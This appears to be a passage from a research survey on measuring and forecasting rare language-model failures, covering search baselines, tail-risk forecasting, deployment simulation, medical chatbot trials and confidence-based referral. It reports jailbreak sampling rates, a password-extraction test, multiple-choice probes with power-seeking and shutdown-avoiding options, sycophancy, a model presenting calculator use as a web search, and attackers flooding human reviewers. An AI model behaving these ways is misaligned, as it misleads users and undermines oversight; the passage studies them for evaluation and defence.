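A retest can confirm that an edit causes damage, but not that finding it required a clever search. That requires the comparison suggested earlier for word-level searches, in which a random search gets the same budget and also retests its worst result. Both searches should apply the same check on meaning. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Accuracy in fresh runs |
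|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
| Average of 100 random edits | 88% |
| Worst of 100 random edits | 60% |
| Worst edit from a guided search with 100 tries | 50% |

The guided search found an edit that lowers the model's confidence by 40 points. A random search with the same budget found one that lowers it by 30, so the guidance accounts for only 10 of the 40 points. The average edit lowers confidence by just 2 points, so neither search's result indicates the effect of ordinary rewording.

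Obadinma and Zhu's test, which removes words in order of importance, is a useful check on stated confidence. It isn't a random-rewording baseline, because it removes information and doesn't select the worst of many edits.

Searches can have very different success rates because one is allowed more attempts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) criticises comparisons that mix success rates from one attempt with success rates from many. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a search with 60 attempts has a 70% chance of at least one success, even though the model is no more vulnerable than in a search with one attempt.

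Success rates also need error margins. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even before allowing for random variation in the model's replies. Set-up details can matter about as much. When they ran the same attack on the same model with small differences in formatting, numerical precision and token filtering, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

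## Estimating how often a discovered failure would occur

Retesting with fresh samples can confirm that a prompt makes a model fail, but it can't show how many users would send that prompt. A search proves only that a failure exists, not that it is frequent or harmful. For example, Sternfeld and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder left out a security check when they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV". How often this failure occurs depends on how many programmers make that typo or another with the same effect, and it does harm only if someone runs the code and uses it to open archives from strangers.

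A search that finds nothing doesn't prove there are no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the program may have tried the wrong kind of edit or stopped too early. A random sample without failures is more informative because it puts a limit on the failure rate. If 10,000 randomly chosen user queries produce no failure, the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in 10 million queries. Ten thousand unsuccessful search attempts give no such limit, because their prompts weren't a random sample of user queries.

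### The expected number of failures

For a single prompt, the calculation is

expected failures = number of queries × chance that a query is this prompt × elicitation probability

The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled reply to the prompt shows the failure. Here are two invented cases, each with 10 million queries:

| | Share of queries | Elicitation probability | Expected failures |
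|---|---|---|---|
| A strange prompt found by a search | 1 in a trillion | 95% | 0.00001 |
| A common typo | 1 in 100 | 2% | 2,000 |

A search that ranks prompts only by elicitation probability would put the strange prompt first, although the typo causes about 200 million times as many failures. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by including each disturbance's likelihood in its objective.

The typo may not cause all 2,000 failures. If the same questions fail 1.5% of the time when users spell them correctly, the typo adds only 500 failures.

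The first row can also mislead, because almost any long prompt is extremely rare if one counts only exact copies. The share of queries with the feature that causes the failure is more useful. If 1 query in 100,000 has that feature and 5% of those queries fail, 10 million queries will produce about 5 failures.

### When an attacker chooses the prompt

A prompt's rarity protects only against accidental failures. An attacker who knows the strange prompt can send it 100 times and get about 95 failures, even if only one in a trillion queries from other users would be that prompt.

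A low elicitation probability offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

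Another model judged these replies, so some of the increase could be false alarms. With 10,000 replies sampled per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests.

The attacker's advantage matters only for failures that someone wants to cause. Many people would like a model to approve a fraudulent claim, but few gain anything by making it misread their own question.

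### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small sample

Repeated sampling can measure the elicitation probability of a known prompt. Developers also need to know about untested prompts, because a deployed model may receive millions of times as many queries as they can test before release. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for using a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among these untested ones.

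They assume that the evaluation queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. These high cut-offs are called extreme quantiles. Q(100), for example, is the 99th percentile and a rough guide to the worst of 100 queries. To forecast Q(n) for a large n, they do the following:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every evaluation query.
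2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher. With 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

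Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the fitted line passes through a probability of 0.1% for the top query in 100 and 1% for the top query in 1,000. Extending the line gives the last three rows:

| n | Score ψ | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the score. None of the 1,000 queries was likely to cause a failure, but the worst of a million is forecast to cause one about a quarter of the time.

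The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, and in its upper tail, log S is almost a straight line. Jones and colleagues, who call their approach the Gumbel-tail method, expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with the steady improvement of language models as training increases, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

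The method gives three forecasts. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they forecast as Q(n). The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the table, it is 1 in 100,000 for a threshold of 13%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

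1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to fail. For 10,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, it is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give a particular harmful answer or a key word from it. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets.

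A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts written for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts, and each question had one misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. This setup is closer to ordinary use because the system prompts weren't written to cause bad behaviour.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10. The log-normal method is a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

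| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned options, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned options, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but some of its errors are large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of 10. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. These large errors were mostly on tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was less than 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasting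 too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The 0.06 error in the fourth row overstates the method's accuracy. It includes questions where some system prompt in the evaluation sample already made the misaligned answer more than 50% likely. For those questions, the worst case must be between 50% and 100%, which limits how far off an estimate can be. On the questions where no prompt in the sample reached 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

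A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling to estimate how often the model gave useful instructions, however they were worded. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce such instructions more than 50% of the time.

In all these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the sample and came from the same source. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, about 1,000 times the largest factor tested.

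### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into parts. One is noise, because the ten highest scores in a small sample depend partly on luck. With the usual estimate of S, this noise tends to make forecasts too high, which fits the finding that only 34% were too low. Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and too high if they are less common.

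The forecast can also miss a whole kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret and sent it prompts designed to extract the password. An automated search produced the endings of 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line reflects only the less effective prompts, and the forecast is far too low.

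The researchers designed that test to make the forecast fail, but it also failed on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050. That forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although it required extending the line only about eightfold.

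Forecasts are even less reliable if deployment queries differ from the evaluation sample. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample for the password test only from the mildest prompts and the deployment set from the rest, the typical error roughly doubled. They also prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. For example, if 2 in every million deployment queries are of a new and dangerous kind, averages hardly change, but a deployment of a million queries has an 86% chance of including at least one.

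Their solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password test, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst prompts much less effective. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work for frontier models.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for every query in the sample. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal state to create an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe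 one.

If 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires white-box access. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different way to measure individual rare events and suggests using the results in the same forecast.

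Angell and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording by having Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The estimated chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. This is a selected worst case, and 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to verify a probability as low as 1 in 8 million. But the 28% is easy to check, and they confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies after fewer samples.

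They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy test because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets.

### Which prompts to sample

An estimate of how often a failure occurs applies only to the distribution of prompts used to make it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour, such as extremely long replies, in stages. For example, if 10% of random prompts produce replies of more than 500 tokens, the method generates more prompts of that kind and measures how many produce more than 2,000. If 10% of these do, and 10% of those in turn produce more than 8,000, the probability that a random prompt produces more than 8,000 tokens is 0.1 ×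 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Unlike most searches, this one tracks how rare its discoveries are. It needed as few as 200 model calls, and it works on models that return only text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But its prompts are random sequences of tokens chosen with the help of another language model, and the rarity estimates varied a lot with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the estimates as failure rates for a deployed model.

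In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the failure rate after release. This method avoids having to estimate the frequency of every typo and phrasing separately, because real conversations already contain them in realistic proportions.

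One study used simulation to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Among those whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, which means 3,520 failures in 10 million queries rather than 170.

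Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, some of which they have since fixed. A more basic limitation is that a simulation can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

### The number of failures found also measures the search

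A model with more known failures is not necessarily less reliable, because the count also depends on the search. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) inadvertently show this in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*. Their program, SEA, has a model answer questions about random paragraphs from Wikipedia, then moves on to paragraphs similar to those where the model got more than half of the questions wrong. The paper compares SEA with Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), in which a language model invents the tasks without an outside source.

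| Model | Failures found by ACD | Failures found by SEA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 203 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 294 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8 | 215 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 203 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 335 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 282 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 247 |

Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as ACD. This is the average of the seven per-model ratios, and dividing the totals gives 32. Both searches tested the same models, so the models' reliability can't explain the difference. The models' ranking also depends on the search, since DeepSeek-R1 ties for the most failures under ACD and for the fewest under SEA.

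The two columns also differ in what counts as a failure, which is a failed task for ACD and a paragraph with mostly wrong answers for SEA. When Song and colleagues compared SEA with another program, AutoBencher, on equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% for SEA and 30% for AutoBencher, a relative difference of 26.7%.

Neither percentage estimates how often these models are wrong about Wikipedia, because SEA is designed to move towards difficult material and its error rate rises as the search continues. The search is also limited to 20,000 calls, which at 25 questions per paragraph covers only about 800 of the 28.8 million paragraphs available.

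Searches that stay close to earlier successes can find many versions of the same failure. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes this problem in searches for prompts that cause toxic replies. Programs that maximise toxicity tend to settle on a group of similar prompts, while those that maximise variety often find weaker ones. A hundred discovered prompts might therefore represent anywhere from one weakness to a hundred. Grouping the prompts by cause before counting would help, as would running several kinds of search.

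Whether a failure transfers to other models depends on its cause. Song and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to fail on the same questions, with o1-mini as an exception. Most models also struggled with the questions that SEA had found for DeepSeek-V3, but did well on those it had found for GPT-4o. Models may plausibly share gaps in knowledge because they learn from similar text. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the questions affected by random nonsense in one model were not correlated with those affected in another. A failure found in one model is a reason to test another, but the second model's elicitation probability has to be measured separately.

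### The case for worst-case search

Random sampling can easily miss a failure that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million queries and is likely to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million random prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, but a deployment of 10 billion queries would include about 100, which is far too many if each failure could cause serious harm.

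A rare failure can matter more than a common one if it is severe enough. If 2,000 people each lose a minute because a model misread a typo, they lose about 33 hours in total. A single reply that exposes a hospital's patient records could do much more damage, so searching for failures like that makes sense even if the expected number of occurrences is well below one.

A search can also find problems that don't appear in past conversations, such as those that arise when a model gets access to a new tool. It produces a specific example that a developer can study to fix the problem, whereas a forecast may give only a probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates estimating the probability of rare events from exploring what they look like.

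The results of a search can also reduce the testing needed to estimate how often a failure would occur. Suppose a search finds a risky feature that appears in 1 of every 100,000 logged queries. A random sample of a million queries would contain only about 10 with that feature, but a developer can pick out 1,000 of them from the logs and test those. Multiplying the share that fail by 1 in 100,000 gives the rate of such failures among all queries. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future simulations, in which they would oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

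## Evidence from real users and from systems that act on confidence

How often a failure occurs depends on how people write, and their messages differ from the prompts that automated search finds. People forget to mention symptoms, type in lower case and add their friends' opinions. Much of the evidence on how such messages affect a model comes from medicine, where doctors can agree in advance on the right advice.

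### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The Oxford-led trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, included 1,298 adults in the UK. Each imagined being the patient in up to two of ten invented cases, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. For each case, they chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

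The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

Participants who used a chatbot chose the right action in at most 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. They named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Those odds imply that the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases.

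The models did much better when the researchers gave them the full case and left people out:

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate at which a relevant condition was named fell by 26 points between the full case and the conversation. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so most of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Making the models less sensitive to wording would not recover those 34 points. The participants had a hard choice. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants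 listed in their final answers, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Missing information explains much of the earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones case didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Even a perfectly stable model would fail on that message without a follow-up question.

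Sensitivity to particular words was less common. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave too much weight to a single term that wasn't central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. With so few conversations, the true share could be from about 1% to 22%.

The paper's best-known example of inconsistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Two people with the headache case sent GPT-4o what Bean and colleagues call very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the messages differed in medical content as well as wording. Each message also got only one reply, so random variation between runs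 could account for some of the difference in advice. The advice to the first person was still dangerous, since the symptoms they described also fit meningitis.

The trial also tested whether language models can stand in for real users. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 simulated conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients also struggled with different cases than people did. These differences are a problem for any study that has a model write "realistic" messages, including most of those below.

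All three chatbots date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

### Typos, spaces and tone

Unlike the trial, a controlled test can hold the medical facts fixed. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited 61 cancer patients' questions, which came with summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They sent the original and edited messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Another model then labelled whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

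The researchers also ran the unedited messages repeatedly and subtracted the variation between those runs. The table gives the remaining effect in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care | Advice on a visit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
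| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The bottom four rows are the most convincing, because spaces, capitals and exclamation marks carry almost no information about an illness. But a patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain has given weaker evidence than one who says they have it, so a doctor might reasonably respond differently to uncertain language.

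Overall accuracy didn't change, so other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Unchanged accuracy isn't very reassuring in medicine, because wrongly telling a sick patient to stay at home usually does more harm than sending a healthy one to a clinic. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

In a separate test with 1,333 exam-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by 5% to 9% under every edit and in every format, including simulated conversations. Swapping the patient's gender, adding typos and changing everything to capitals all lowered accuracy by about the same amount, which is odd. Something else may have differed between the edited and unedited runs. Passing the original text through the same editing software without changing it would have been a useful check.

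It is harder to establish whether people are steadier than models. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave messages with similar edits to 36 medical students and four models, and concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style. They relied on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the edited one. This measure is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer, and the models almost never recommended self-care. A model that recommended self-care for the same 2% of patients before and after an edit would be perfectly stable but score only 0.14 bits. Students who recommended it 40% of the time and changed 20% of their answers would score 0.26 bits.

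*The MedPerturb Dataset* also shows that results depend heavily on the set-up. Its models had to answer yes or no in the role of a physician, so there was hardly any self-care advice that could change. In the earlier study, models wrote ordinary replies to patients, and self-care advice changed the most.

Current models cope better with slang and typos than older language software did, as *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes, though inconsistent or irrelevant details can still mislead them. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models are less accurate when cases are told in the patient's voice. A Gemini model wrote those retellings, so they may not resemble what patients would write.

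### A relative's opinion and a missing blood test

In a newer study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's publicly available health tool on 60 written cases in January 2026. Each case had 16 versions, which differed in the patient's race and gender, in whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and in whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

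That last addition mattered mainly in borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without the added statement and 13.3% with it. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the tool recommended too little care in 17.9% of responses without the statement and 13.4% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. This pattern is what one would expect if the statement affects the choice between options that are nearly tied.

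Leaving out test results and vital signs had a much larger effect. When a patient could safely stay at home, the tool recommended it 65.6% of the time with these measurements and 4.7% without them. It recommended more care instead, which may be sensible when information is missing but would send many healthy people to a doctor.

The worst errors barely depended on the version. In 28 of 32 responses to a severe asthma attack, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. A search for unstable prompts could easily miss this case because the answer was so consistently wrong. The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies in the abstract covers only the asthma case and one of diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool made no such errors in 128 responses to four classic emergencies, such as stroke, so the rate across all six was 17%.

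One result suggests that irrelevant details can stop a safety notice from appearing. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the tool displayed a crisis notice in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory values and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them. For another suicidal patient, the notice appeared more often with the measurements than without them, so engineers could not fix the problem by assuming that the measurements always shift the result in the same direction.

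### Stating an opinion instead of asking

People often tell a chatbot what they believe rather than ask it a question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) measured how this affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They took 40 questions with no single right answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of the same idea or its opposite. Some statements were plain, and others began with phrases like "I believe" or "I am convinced".

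GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, plain statements produced more, beliefs more still, and convictions the most. Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and the other types. If that means 24% of the scale, the gap is 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

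Framing can also have a large effect in other settings. In an experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users' opinions 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend, 5% of the time with neutral framing, and 2% when it asked for an expert's honest assessment.

These framings are far more common than anything a word-level search produces, so even a small effect per message could affect many people. But they affect agreement rather than accuracy, and someone who states an opinion about pasta may want agreement more than a balanced assessment. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its summary that the study used synthetic prompts and single replies. Nobody has yet shown that the same gap appears in real conversations or on questions with a correct answer.

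Telling the model to rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

### What a referral threshold does with a collapse

None of these experiments included a system that acted on the model's confidence. Suppose a clinic uses a model to answer patients' messages. The system sends the model's answer if its confidence is above 0.8 and otherwise passes the message to a nurse.

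| Effect of the wording | Model's answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | 0.9 | The patient gets the right answer at once |
| Collapse | Right | 0.4 | A nurse answers later |
| Flip and collapse | Wrong | 0.4 | A nurse can catch the error |
| Flip with high confidence | Wrong | 0.9 | The patient gets the wrong answer |

Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages a day and the system refers 1,000 of them to nurses, who spend five minutes on each, or 83 hours in total. If 1% of the other 9,000 messages contain an abbreviation that makes the model's confidence collapse, the nurses get 90 more messages and 7.5 more hours of work, an increase of 9%. If the nurses answer 5% of messages wrongly, four or five patients who would otherwise have had a right answer get a wrong one.

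If the abbreviation instead makes the model give wrong answers with 0.9 confidence, all 90 patients get a wrong answer. The nurses' workload doesn't change, so nothing alerts the clinic.

The collapse is usually the less harmful failure, but a patient with chest pain may not be able to wait for a nurse. The clinic could reduce this risk by sorting referred messages by urgency and immediately telling every waiting patient which symptoms need an ambulance.

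The size of the fall matters less than whether it crosses the threshold. A fall from 0.99 to 0.82 has no effect, while one from 0.82 to 0.78 causes a referral. The falls of 11 to 19 points that Obadinma and Zhu found would push a typical stated confidence of 90% below the threshold. Some referrals would also happen by chance. If the model gives its usual answer to a message 90% of the time, a system that asks it five times and sends only unanimous answers will refer that message 41% of the time.

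Raising the threshold catches more wrong answers but creates more work, and it can't catch an error made with 0.99 confidence. To set the threshold well, a clinic would need to know how often its patients' wording produces the result in each row of the table.

### Systems that ignore confidence

The chatbots in the Oxford trial had no confidence threshold and sent every reply. In such a system, a collapse in confidence matters only if it changes the answer, which is more likely when the system samples its replies.

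Users may still form their own impression of confidence. One participant in the trial justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That impression came from the tone of the text, which could sound equally confident whether the model's confidence was 0.9 or 0.4. A person who relies on tone is applying a kind of threshold, but the model's actual probabilities may never trigger it.

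### Attackers who overload the reviewers

An attacker can use the referral rule to overload the clinic's nurses. If the nurses can handle about 1,000 messages a day, another 1,000 low-confidence messages double the queue, and real patients wait. The clinic may then lower the threshold or hurry the nurses, and either response lets more errors through.

The attacker doesn't need an automated search for this, because anyone can write vague or difficult questions, which should get low confidence anyway. A search becomes more useful if the attacker can change text that every message shares, such as the system prompt, because one edit could then push ordinary patients' messages into the queue too. Per-account message limits would help against a flood from a few senders but not against an edited system prompt. A sudden rise in the referral rate across all accounts would be a better warning sign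 of such an edit.

An attacker who wants a false claim approved needs the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence, because a collapse in confidence would bring in a human reviewer.

### Why incidents would be hard to trace

None of these studies links a real accident to a prompt that collapsed a model's confidence. The Oxford participants acted out invented cases, and in the other medical tests no patient followed the advice.

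Even if a thorough search of public incident reports found no such accident, that would be weak evidence of safety. A patient who waits too long for a nurse can't tell that a confidence score caused the delay. To identify the cause, someone would have to keep the original message and its score, then run the original and a reworded version enough times to rule out chance. A confident wrong answer would probably be recorded as an ordinary mistake, because there would be no other wording of the patient's message to compare it with.

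Suppose collapses caused 1,000 harmful delays a year, the people responsible investigated 1 in 100, and 1 in 20 investigations tested other wordings. Investigators would trace an average of one case every two years, and in about 61% of years they would trace none. Many traced cases might also stay private.

A company that refers low-confidence messages could measure the problem directly by taking a random sample of them, rewording each without changing its meaning, and counting how many the system would then answer correctly without a referral.
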